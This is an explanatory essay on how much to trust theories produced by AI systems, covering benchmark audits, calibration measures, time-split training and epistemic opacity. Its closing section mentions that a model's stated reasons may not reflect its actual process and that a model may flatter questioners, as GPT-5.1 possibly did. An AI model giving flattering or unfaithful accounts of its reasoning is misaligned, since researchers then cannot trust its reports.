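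José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years working out how certain segments of DNA spread between unrelated species of bacteria. The segments travel inside virus particles, but a virus that attacks bacteria usually infects only a few species. The team found that the segments build their own shells and attach them to tails from many different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. In early 2025, before publishing this result, the team asked the co-scientist the same question. Within two days the system produced several hypotheses and ranked the right one first.

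The complete answer could not have been in the training data, but much of it had already been published. New Scientist reported that the researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper, which showed that segments of this family take tails from viruses. At the time, they thought a segment could only use tails from a virus in the same cell, so the main remaining step was to drop that assumption. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already appeared in different places and that the system had put them together.

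Putting the pieces together was useful, and people who had the same pieces took longer to do it. But the track record is only one question, and the people who chose it and supplied the background already knew the answer. After one success in one trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another success at 67%, not much more than the 50% it gives with no trials. A better test would use 50 unpublished results from laboratories that agreed beforehand to report every outcome, and would check each answer against everything the system could have read.

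In November 2025, Edison Scientific published more systematic figures for Kosmos, a system that reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours and then writes a report. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 81 (79%) accurate. Accuracy varied by type of statement. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share | Range |
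|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85% | 74–92% |
| Claims about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82% | 64–92% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 19 | 11 | 58% | 36–77% |

A theory consists largely of interpretation, so the 58% figure is the most relevant, and the overall 79% would make a reader too confident. If a theory depended on three such interpretations, each with an independent 58% chance of being right, all three would be right only 19% of the time. The 58% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 19 statements. It also depends on expert judgement, because settling an interpretation may need a new experiment, while a scientist can check other statements by rerunning an analysis or looking up a paper.

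### Physics problems with known answers

Most AI track records in physics come from benchmarks, sets of problems with known answers. In 2026 some scores looked poor. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. But physicists who used such models in their work thought they were better than their scores indicated. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists, mostly at Yale, to find out whether the models or the tests were at fault.

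On four of the six benchmarks, the original grading had rejected every attempt GPT-5.6 Sol made at 250 questions. The physicists examined these questions and found that the question or its official answer was faulty in 143 cases. In another 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer. One such answer was P/(3√6), which equals the official answer, √6P/18. The model had made a physics error in the remaining 12. Across all six benchmarks, it had made physics errors on 19 of 308 such questions.

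The headline result in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* is that 12 of 250 apparent failures were real. That share, about 5%, is not the model's error rate, and it leaves out questions that the model got right only some of the time. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the average score rose from 47% to 79% after the corrections, so about a fifth of the answers were still wrong. On CritPt, the average rose to 87.5%. The article's figure of 94% counts a CritPt problem as solved if any of four attempts is right, which is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right.

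The audit shows that a record can make a system look worse than it is, and that outside judges also make mistakes. Sky News Arabia describes another test, in which an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 problems, some of them unpublished. The model sometimes disagreed with the experts' solutions, and when the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle mistakes in some of it. Laplace's rule gives the model a 96% chance of solving the next problem of this kind.

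That is a good reason to trust its answer to another such problem, but not to give Chandrasekaran's theory a credence of 96%, even if the same model did the calculations. Someone who writes a benchmark problem has already chosen the assumptions and made sure they lead to a definite answer, while a theorist has to choose the assumptions without knowing whether any set will work.

John Sous of Yale, one of the researchers behind the audit, told the News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But he thinks interesting physics begins when people find something confusing and build a model to explain it, a process he calls "very artistic". His team's experience supports this view. The researchers gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of AI agents that have made progress on open problems in mathematics, and the agents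 did not fully solve any of them.

The model still makes mistakes. In one problem, it copied a minus sign in three of its four attempts from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. In another, about an exploding projectile, it applied a correct principle to fragments that land at different times, a case where the principle holds only with a further assumption. On a benchmark, checking against the official answer reveals such mistakes. Hsu made a similar mistake when he misapplied his own 2014 result, and it took other physicists to find it.

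Choosing the reference class for a new theory, meaning the group of past cases that determines the success rate, is difficult. GPT-6 Astra has done many successful calculations, while physicists have proposed many theories of quantum gravity and experiments have confirmed none of them. Chandrasekaran's preprint belongs to both groups. The group that fits it best, theories of quantum gravity produced with Astra, has no tested members. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the recent successes of AI in science have mostly been powerful predictors, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, which don't provide a clear theoretical understanding. A broader class of AI discoveries would therefore consist mainly of predictions, which are a poor guide to how often an AI-generated theory is right.

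### Good results from poor reasoning

A record of routine successes would count for more if it showed that a system investigates problems well in general. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more than 25,000 runs across eight areas. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, followed a known procedure. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

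Each step in the agents' written reasoning was labelled as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or revising a belief. In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71%, it never revised a belief. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of runs, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

Many of these agents still succeeded. They ignored evidence most often on the tasks with a known procedure, in 82% of runs, yet the best agents came close to full marks on some of those tasks. A reader could not have told from the scores alone that agents had ignored evidence. On the tasks that required hypotheses, agents ignored evidence in 60% of runs, and even the best agent scored below 60% in the widest versions of the two chemistry tasks. The chance that four to six attempts at these chemistry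 tasks would all succeed was below 5%.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process cannot justify the knowledge such agents produce. Outcomes can still justify some of it. People trust a thermometer, which does not reason, because its readings have agreed with those of other thermometers. But this kind of trust extends only to conditions like those in which the readings were compared.

If the usual explanation is right in 90 out of 100 puzzles, an agent that always gives it, whatever the evidence, will score 90%. An agent that weighs the evidence and solves 90% of both the ordinary and the surprising puzzles will get the same score. But on the ten surprising puzzles, where the usual explanation is wrong, the first agent gets none right and the second gets nine. People usually want a new theory because the usual explanation has failed, so a theory from the first agent would deserve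 much less trust.

The study tested only GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI, and newer models may handle evidence better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also did the labelling, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced it. Despite these limits, the comparison between models is useful. Differences in their reasoning ability explained far more of the variation in success than the software that connected them to their tools. A system's track record is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform after its developer replaces the underlying model.

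### Training a model on the past

Experiments may not test today's theories of quantum gravity for decades, but we can check whether an AI system is able to produce past theories that experiments have already tested. A time-split test does this by training a model only on texts from before a certain date and asking it for something that scientists discovered later. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

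Physicists could score the result fairly objectively by checking whether the theory gives the right values for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. A system that found Nordström's theory instead of general relativity would fail both checks.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that a language model could make a discovery like general relativity. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains his argument. He grants that a model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it would have had no reason to adopt them. Models learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce. A model could have explained Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, as astronomers did. Einstein instead began by imagining what a person in free fall would feel.

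Einstein had already published that starting point by 1911, so Hassabis's test would not settle this question. A model that had read it would only have to complete the theory. To test whether a machine can take the first step, developers would need a training cutoff of about 1906. They would also need to avoid asking for a theory in which acceleration and gravity are equivalent, because that prompt would reveal the step.

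Several groups have built models of roughly the right kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions Ranke-4B, a set of models with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. Einstein's papers on gravity from before 1913 are in German, so TypewriterLM's training data would have covered them only through English accounts. The larger model in *Introducing talkie* has 13 billion parameters, but it was trained on texts published before 1931, which cover general relativity. Its developers treat the 1911 question as a future test.

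Michael Hla has come closer to an actual attempt with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters. The page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes training first on texts from before 1900, then on old physics texts, and finally with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. It also says that this version starts from a different base model because the standard one contains some data from after 1900.

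Nobody has reported that any of these models found general relativity. Their failure to find it would be weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, because they are small and learned from far less text than current models, and that text is of poor quality. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, with the same computing power, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions.

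If a model did succeed, its developers would have to show that the answer wasn't in its training data. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Talkie's developers used a classifier to remove later material, but facts about the Second World War and the United Nations still got through. They also tested the model on nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events, and its prediction error rose sharply for events after 1930. The average error therefore looked right even though the model had learned some later facts.

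*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, found the same limitation in this kind of measurement and added a direct test, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests leakage. But by the rule of three, a model that answered none of 1,000 questions about later events correctly might still have learned 0.3% of such facts, and one page about curved spacetime could be enough to spoil the test.

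Later training can also pass on modern knowledge. Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers while they taught it to follow instructions. In a test of discovery, a judge trained on general relativity might unintentionally reward each step towards it. A person who reads through 10,000 proposed theories and recognises Einstein's can have a similar effect. That would show that the model can generate the theory, but not that it can pick it out from the other 9,999, so the model should have to choose its best answer before anyone reads them.

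One rediscovery would be too few to estimate how often a model's theories are right. Researchers would learn more by asking a model trained on texts up to 1880 for theories of matter, light and heat. They should include questions to which the popular answers of the time were wrong, such as whether the planet Vulcan existed and whether atoms were vortices in the ether. Later experiments have already settled many of these questions, so researchers could calculate a success rate for the model's fundamental theories, provided they counted every theory it proposed. They could then repeat the experiment with larger models to see whether the rate improves, which they would need to know before applying it to a system like GPT-6 Astra.

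## Calibration of an AI system's confidence

A system's overall success rate doesn't show which of its theories to trust most. Many AI systems can state how confident they are in each claim, but these numbers are useful only if claims given 90% confidence turn out right much more often than claims given 20%. Ideally, the 90% claims are right about 90% of the time. This match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true is called calibration.

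Calibration is different from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything specific about that day's weather. A system that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly but always states 60% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that takes both qualities into account. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

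Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0. Suppose a system makes 100 claims, states 90% confidence in each, and 70 are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The score is the average over all 100 claims, (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100, or 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would also score 0.25. The table compares four ways of forecasting the same 100 claims.

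| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.25 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.25 |
| 70% for every claim | 0.21 |
| 90% for 50 claims (45 true) and 50% for the other 50 (25 true) | 0.17 |

The last two forecasts are both perfectly calibrated, but the last one scores better because it separates safer claims from riskier ones. A laboratory needs this separation when it can test only some of its candidates.

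Overconfidence does more damage when a theory depends on several claims. If an AI system states three independent claims with 90% confidence in each, all three should be true 73% of the time. But if claims stated with that confidence are true only 70% of the time, the chance that all three are true falls to 34%.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold is the best-documented scientific AI system that estimates the confidence of its own predictions. Its accuracy first became clear at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined or will soon determine, but have not yet published. Research groups submit predictions without seeing the measured structures, so they can't adjust their methods to fit them. Independent assessors then compare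 the predictions with the measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, and its typical prediction scored above 90 out of 100 on the main measure.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates local accuracy, meaning how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours will match the measured ones. A score of 90 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the structure is right. The developers call scores above 90 very high and scores below 50 very low. One part of the network learned to predict the score from experimentally measured structures.

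Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, says that high confidence scores have matched later experiments very consistently. X-ray crystallography is one demanding test. To locate the atoms in a crystal, crystallographers need both the strength of the X-rays it scatters and their phases (how the waves line up with one another), but a detector records only the strength. They can estimate the phases from a model of a similar structure, but this usually fails if the model is poor. *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases where AlphaFold's predictions worked after every model based on known structures had failed, and one where the protein had a new fold. The main crystallography programs also convert pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, into an estimate of how uncertain each atom's position is.

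These successes are not a random sample, because proteins that form good crystals tend to have stable shapes, which are easier to predict, and laboratories are more likely to report a prediction that worked. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) conclude that AlphaFold's predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

High confidence can also mislead someone who misunderstands what the score measures. Because pLDDT is a local score, two halves of a protein can both score above 90 while the prediction joins them at the wrong angle. AlphaFold provides a separate score for the relative position of the halves. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, but AlphaFold usually predicts only one, so an accurate prediction may be useless to a chemist whose drug binds to another shape. AlphaFold 2 also left out bound molecules such as metal ions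 and drugs, which can change a protein's shape.

Some regions of proteins have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually gives these disordered regions low confidence scores and appropriately draws them as loose ribbons. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how proteins bind to other molecules, but it builds structures by diffusion, which starts from random atomic positions and removes the noise step by step. AlphaFold 3's developers warned that this method can produce a plausible structure where none exists. They reduced the problem by training the model partly on structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold, which show disordered regions as ribbons.

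AI programs still have trouble predicting how small molecules, called ligands, bind to proteins. In 2025 a group in Basel tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs on protein–ligand structures published after the programs' training data ended. The programs did much worse on complexes unlike those in their training data, so a chemist working on a new kind of drug can't rely on the average success rate.

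### Screening out hallucinations

Rathkopf uses AlphaFold 3 to argue that scientists can use generative AI even though it will always produce some hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. In his view, a hallucination threatens science only if it changes what people conclude and nobody can tell when it is likely to occur. The second condition doesn't hold when a model has a good confidence score, because people can then tell when a hallucination is likely.

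Suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and 90 of those errors are among the 200 least confident predictions. A laboratory that sets these 200 aside has 10 errors left among 800 predictions, an error rate of about 1%. It knows roughly how large the risk is, but not which 10 predictions are wrong.

A model that generates incorrect structures might also generate incorrect confidence scores. Rathkopf replies that the scores do not have to be infallible, as long as they have agreed with experiments across a wide range of cases.

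His other example is GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. It produces many forecasts from the same starting conditions with different random noise, and the disagreement among them is used as a measure of uncertainty. Meteorologists check this measure with the spread–skill ratio, which divides the typical spread of the forecasts around their average by the typical error of that average. A ratio of 1 means the spread matches the error. If the forecasts typically lie 2 degrees from their average but the average is typically wrong by 4 degrees, the ratio is 0.5 and the model is overconfident. *GenCast* (2023) reports ratios close to 1 for forecasts at least two or three days ahead.

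Another check is to see where the actual weather falls among the forecasts. If fifty forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are put in order, the true value can fall below them all, above them all, or in one of the 49 gaps between them. For a calibrated model, it should fall in each of these 51 places equally often, so it should lie outside the range of forecasts about 4% of the time. GenCast came close to this after one to three days, and in most cases closer than the leading conventional system.

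Rathkopf's argument works well for these two systems because they belong to mature sciences. AlphaFold's developers had a large archive of measured structures, and GenCast's developers had decades of weather data, reconstructed partly with physical models. Both groups also keep receiving new results against which they can check the systems' confidence. A developer building a confidence score for theories of quantum gravity would have no confirmed theories to train it on.

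Measuring disagreement between runs cannot detect an error that every run shares. Weather forecasters would soon discover such an error because they can compare their forecasts with the actual weather within days.

### Forecasting experiments before the results are known

Language models can produce a confidence estimate for any claim, including a new theory. The closest thing to a test of these estimates is to have the models predict the results of experiments they have not seen. Several studies have done this, and their findings conflict.

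*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version that changed the result, for example by reversing its direction, but kept the methods the same. Models and human experts had to pick the real abstract. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 66.2% for the experts who knew most about the topic.

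The models might have seen the abstracts in training, so Luo and colleagues looked for statistical signs of memorised text. They found these signs for the Gettysburg Address but not for BrainBench. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. A small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, still beat the experts.

Luo and colleagues measured each model's confidence by the difference in perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model) between the two versions. The models were right more often when this difference was larger. The researchers call this calibration, but it shows only that the confidence ranking was informative. An overconfident model, whose confidence rose from 98% to 99.9% as its accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, would pass the same test.

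Later studies with harder questions found much weaker performance. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Many require a number or an explanation instead of a multiple-choice answer. Fifteen models without web search got between 14% and 26% right, and experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%.

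The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. They got about 5% right when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% right when they gave the highest. The models also gave these ratings, but their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The models' stated confidence was no better at predicting whether they were right.

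However, the models' accuracy did rise with the experts' ratings, so a laboratory that used these models would have done better to ask a specialist, rather than the models, which predictions to trust.

The results may differ from BrainBench's partly because the researchers measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from each model's internal probabilities, and warned that asking for it in words may be less reliable. Sehwag and colleagues asked in words, as most users do. Companies often keep the internal probabilities of their best models private, so outsiders cannot always use Luo and colleagues' method. The models in SciPredict, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also no longer the strongest available.

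Machine learning is a convenient field for such tests because researchers can run new experiments quickly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would do better, using 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. A version of GPT-4.1 trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up papers was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it clearly beat a group of 25 human experts. General-purpose models such as o3 did no better than chance, so its forecasting ability seems to have come largely from training on past outcomes.

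Newer general-purpose models do better. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts by five current models with 269 experimental results. Each experiment ran a machine-learning program with a change that a model had proposed. The results were new, so the models could not have seen them, but they may have read about the old public competitions that supplied the tasks. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. Its forecasts shared 49% of their variation with the results (R² = 0.49).

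Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved a program by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually underestimate very large improvements, because they are partly due to luck, which nobody can predict.

To judge calibration, a reader has to start from the forecast and ask what happened on average when a model predicted a change of a given size. The published figures are enough to work this out. The line that Bansal and colleagues fitted for Opus 5.5 has a slope of 0.61, and dividing R² by that slope gives the slope of the line in the other direction:

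0.49 ÷ 0.61 = 0.80

The real improvement was therefore about 0.8 standard deviations for every one that Opus 5.5 predicted. The same calculation gives 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.62 for Kimi K3, the weakest model. All five models predicted too large a change on average, the opposite of what the original comparison suggests.

Economics provides the most direct test of numerical confidence. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments. She asked the models to predict the size of each effect and give a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She used only papers whose results first appeared after a model's training data ended, gave the models no web access, and checked whether unusually good forecasts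 suggested that the results had leaked.

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time and were wider for effects that were harder to predict. The models were therefore reasonably well calibrated, at least on this sample. However, Astra's forecasts came from only 21 papers, and no human experts answered the same questions.

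*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes social science research in which GPT-4 often predicted the direction and relative size of effects better than experts did, even for unpublished studies. It also cites work that found blind spots in models' predictions for experiments about gender, ethnicity and social norms. A model that is well calibrated on average could therefore still be overconfident on the topic a reader cares about.

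Average accuracy can hide large differences between forecasting tasks, even within one field. In the machine-learning study, GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Most of these experiments apply familiar methods to new cases, and Vivalt asks what economists gain from research whose results a model can already forecast so well. A new fundamental theory, however, is interesting because it claims something that existing knowledge does not lead people to expect.

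### Claims that nobody resolves

Researchers can measure calibration only on claims that are eventually resolved, which excludes untestable theories. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims at 90% confidence. Scientists test 900 of them and find that 810 are true, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. If only 10 of the 100 untested claims are true, the system is far too confident about those, but the calibration measurement will not show it.

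Many claims stay unresolved even in a field with plenty of experiments. AI models drew 14,103 questions from the research plans in Vivalt's study, but only about a tenth reached the main sample, mostly because the published papers did not report a clearly matching result. Economists may be more likely to report some kinds of result than others, so good calibration on that tenth may not extend to the rest.

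One partial remedy is to break a theory into parts and ask for a probability for each. Suppose an AI system gives a 60% chance that the axioms of Chandrasekaran's theory are consistent, a 50% chance that the theory can include matter if they are, and a 5% chance that the theory describes nature if both hold. The theory's overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 1.5%. Mathematicians and physicists could settle the first two questions without an experiment. After enough questions of this kind, they could check whether, for example, the claims to which the system gives a 60% chance are true about 60% of the time.

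This also shows when a system's confidence estimates are inconsistent. A system that gives matter a 30% chance of fitting into the theory cannot reasonably give the whole theory 40%. But good calibration on the first two questions would be only weak evidence that the 5% is well calibrated, and the 5% is the only one of the three numbers that concerns nature.

Another remedy is to forecast consequences that experimenters can check sooner. Physicists have proposed placing two tiny masses close together and testing whether gravity alone can entangle them. Most theories in which gravity is quantum predict that it can, while Oppenheim's theory predicts that it cannot. An AI system could publish its probability of entanglement now, and the experiment would eventually add one result to its record. The result would be much less useful for judging any particular theory of quantum gravity, since string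 theory and Chandrasekaran's theory both predict entanglement.

Developers could also measure how calibration changes as claims move further from a system's training data. They would take claims that have been confirmed or refuted, group them by distance, and compare stated confidence with results in each group. If claims given 90% confidence were right 88% of the time close to the training data, 80% further out and 65% further still, a reader would know to trust a 90% less for something entirely new. For proteins, biologists can measure distance by counting how many amino acids two sequences share, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a theory of quantum gravity is from the physics a model has learned.

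Calibration may not worsen steadily with distance either. For a weather model, a simple measure of distance is the time between the forecast and the weather it predicts. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes a model whose 50 forecasts spread too widely at 6 hours and too narrowly from 24 hours, after which its calibration gradually improved. Someone who had measured it only at 6 and 24 hours would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its calibration on day ten.

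Researchers could also ask models trained only on old texts how probable each theory of the time was, which would test confidence in theories rather than in single results. Testing low probabilities would require many theories. If a calibrated model gave each of 60 theories a 5% probability, about three should be right, but there would still be nearly a 5% chance that none were.

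## Relying on a theory that nobody fully understands

An AI system can have a good track record and well-calibrated confidence even if nobody can follow how it works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this epistemic opacity. In 2009 he defined a process as opaque to a person who does not know every step that matters to whether its result is right. He also described a stronger kind, in which human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all those steps. A climate simulation is opaque in this stronger sense because nobody could go through its trillions of arithmetic steps. People did write the equations it solves, though, which is not true of a neural network. The philosopher Zakharova points out in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that anyone with access to a network can inspect its mathematics and still have no idea what reasoning lies behind a prediction.

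### Opaque theorists and unreadable theories

An opaque process can produce a clear theory. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish an oracle from an AI theorist. An oracle gives accurate predictions without showing how they follow from the inputs. An AI theorist may be just as opaque inside, but it produces a mathematical theory that people can read and test. They see no need to look inside the theorist, because journals accept theories from human authors without requiring scans of their brains.

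The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks call a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Anyone who knows that force equals mass times acceleration can see that the same push will speed up a full cart less than an empty one. The gluon formula that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed is similarly intelligible to specialists, because they can see that the amplitude vanishes whenever one of the factors is zero, even though they don't know how the model found the formula.

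Kaiser and colleagues also draw on Emily Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty. A calculator can work out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 in any order and get 120, so it doesn't matter if the order is hidden. But if a network predicted earthquakes from radio noise, seismologists would want evidence that radio noise is related to earthquakes, which they couldn't get by following the network's arithmetic.

Some results, such as the 17-million-line Riemann proof, are too long for anyone to read in full, though a mathematician could follow any single step. Zakharova calls knowledge weakly opaque if only a few experts have it or if it is difficult but possible to get, and strongly opaque if no human has it or can get it.

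A true theory might be too complex for anyone to understand. The commentator Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* that human science depends on compressing nature into short formulas, and that some stable, useful patterns may be too complex for that. He gives the example of language, since developers built models that use it without writing down simple laws for it. If a law needed a billion coefficients and had no shorter form, reading it at one coefficient per second would take about 32 years, and the reader would still not see what it implied. A theory of quantum gravity may not fit on one line, even though the equations of general relativity do.

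### Justification without transparency

Eamon Duede, like Mizrahi, argues that opacity is harmless when scientists use a network only to find ideas that they later justify by other means. In 2021, for instance, DeepMind and a group of mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others. The mathematicians used the network to identify which properties mattered, then formed a conjecture from them. Their first version agreed with large sets of examples but was false. They then proved a corrected version, and the proof does not depend on the network.

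Duede's argument holds only if the theory is later justified. If no experiment is possible, people can still check the derivations of a readable theory, though this does little to support its claim about nature. They cannot do most of this checking themselves if the theory is unreadable.

Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek published in 2018, starts from the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Users don't need to understand how the process works as long as they have outside evidence that it is reliable. For a computer simulation, they can get this evidence by verifying that the program solves its equations correctly, validating its results against measurements, testing whether the results hold after small changes, and asking experts to assess it.

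An untestable theory from a language model lacks much of this evidence. There are no measurements to validate the theory against, and the model was not solving given equations that someone could use to verify its work. Rerunning the model with different prompts would not expose a mistake that it makes every time. Experts can assess the theory only as far as they understand it. The model's reliability on other questions is still evidence, but someone has to show that it extends to this one.

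### Zakharova's trilemma

Zakharova asks whether AlphaFold's predictions count as scientific knowledge when nobody has measured the proteins. She sets out three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
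3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

Biologists have no general theory of protein folding from which AlphaFold's structures follow. If the structures are still knowledge, the second claim implies that the principle behind them is knowledge too. But that principle could only be inside AlphaFold, where nobody can read it, which contradicts the third claim.

She keeps the first claim because biologists build on structures from AlphaFold's database without measuring them first. She defends the second claim with a lottery analogy. Someone with one ticket in a million knows the odds but does not know that the ticket will lose. Likewise, a biologist who knows how often AlphaFold is right does not thereby know that a particular structure is right. She also imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries. If the guru's predictions were already knowledge,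 she says, the guru ought to get the prize.

Zakharova therefore gives up the third claim. She relies on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise, so science can know something that no individual knows. On this view, knowledge must take the form of claims, come from a system that filters out errors, and feed into further research. She argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle can meet all three conditions.

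This solution works only if AlphaFold contains a principle of protein folding. Zakharova assumes for the sake of argument that it does, but acknowledges that it might rely on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold, which would leave no hidden principle for science to know. It seems simpler to weaken the second claim, so that a reliable method of learning from data can take the place of a known theory. Zakharova objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, which she had assumed from the start. But reliability is what a reader needs to set a credence, just as the ticket holder is right to be 99.9999% sure that the ticket will lose, even if that doesn't count as knowing it.

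Predictions derived from an accepted theory can be false too. Zakharova cites Neptune's existence as a prediction that arguably counted as knowledge before anyone saw the planet, but Le Verrier used the same law of gravitation to predict Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

Bird's condition that errors be filtered out is the hardest one to meet when a theory is untestable. Biologists find out where AlphaFold goes wrong because laboratories keep measuring new proteins, but nothing comparable would expose a false theory of quantum gravity. Zakharova also writes that it would not matter if machines wrote and reviewed a paper that no human ever read, as long as further research could build on it. But if the theory is untestable, AI systems could review, cite and extend a false law for years without detecting the error. Bird's condition should therefore require evidence that the filter catches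 the relevant kind of error, which a review process alone does not provide.

### Testimony from people and from machines

Scientists accept many things they cannot check. A physicist who relies on the Cassini test of general relativity trusts the people who know how the spacecraft's radio worked, without having inspected it. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, asks why scientists should treat explanations from AI agents differently from those of people, whose brains are also opaque. She answers that people who give unreliable explanations lose their reputation, that the scientific community can exclude those who commit misconduct, and that colleagues can question them. An AI agent has no career to lose, nobody can meaningfully punish it, and its answers may not reflect how it reached its result.

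Sanctions work only if someone eventually discovers the mistake. A physicist can have a long and distinguished career working on a false theory that nobody can test, so on this point people and machines differ less than Mo suggests. Faked data or careless algebra can still ruin a person's reputation. AI companies have reputations too, but they would probably lose few customers over one bad theory of quantum gravity.

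Questioning a model can help someone find out whether a step in its theory is valid, even if the model's stated reasons are not its actual ones. Suppose a model drops a term from an equation and, when a physicist asks why, answers that the term vanishes because of a symmetry. The physicist can check whether it does. If so, the step is valid, even if the model actually dropped the term to reach a formula it had seen in training.

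Other answers describe the process. A model might say that it tried six other approaches and they all failed, or that it did not know the expected result beforehand. Such claims matter for judging whether a theory has alternatives and whether it predicted a result or accommodated it, but readers cannot check them from the finished paper. A model may also say what the questioner seems to want to hear, as GPT-5.1 may have done when it praised Oppenheim's objection to Hsu's paper after missing the flaw itself. If a model can give a convincing account of its process for 95% of its right theories and 90% of its wrong ones, hearing such an account raises a reader's confidence that a theory is right from 10% to only 10.5%.

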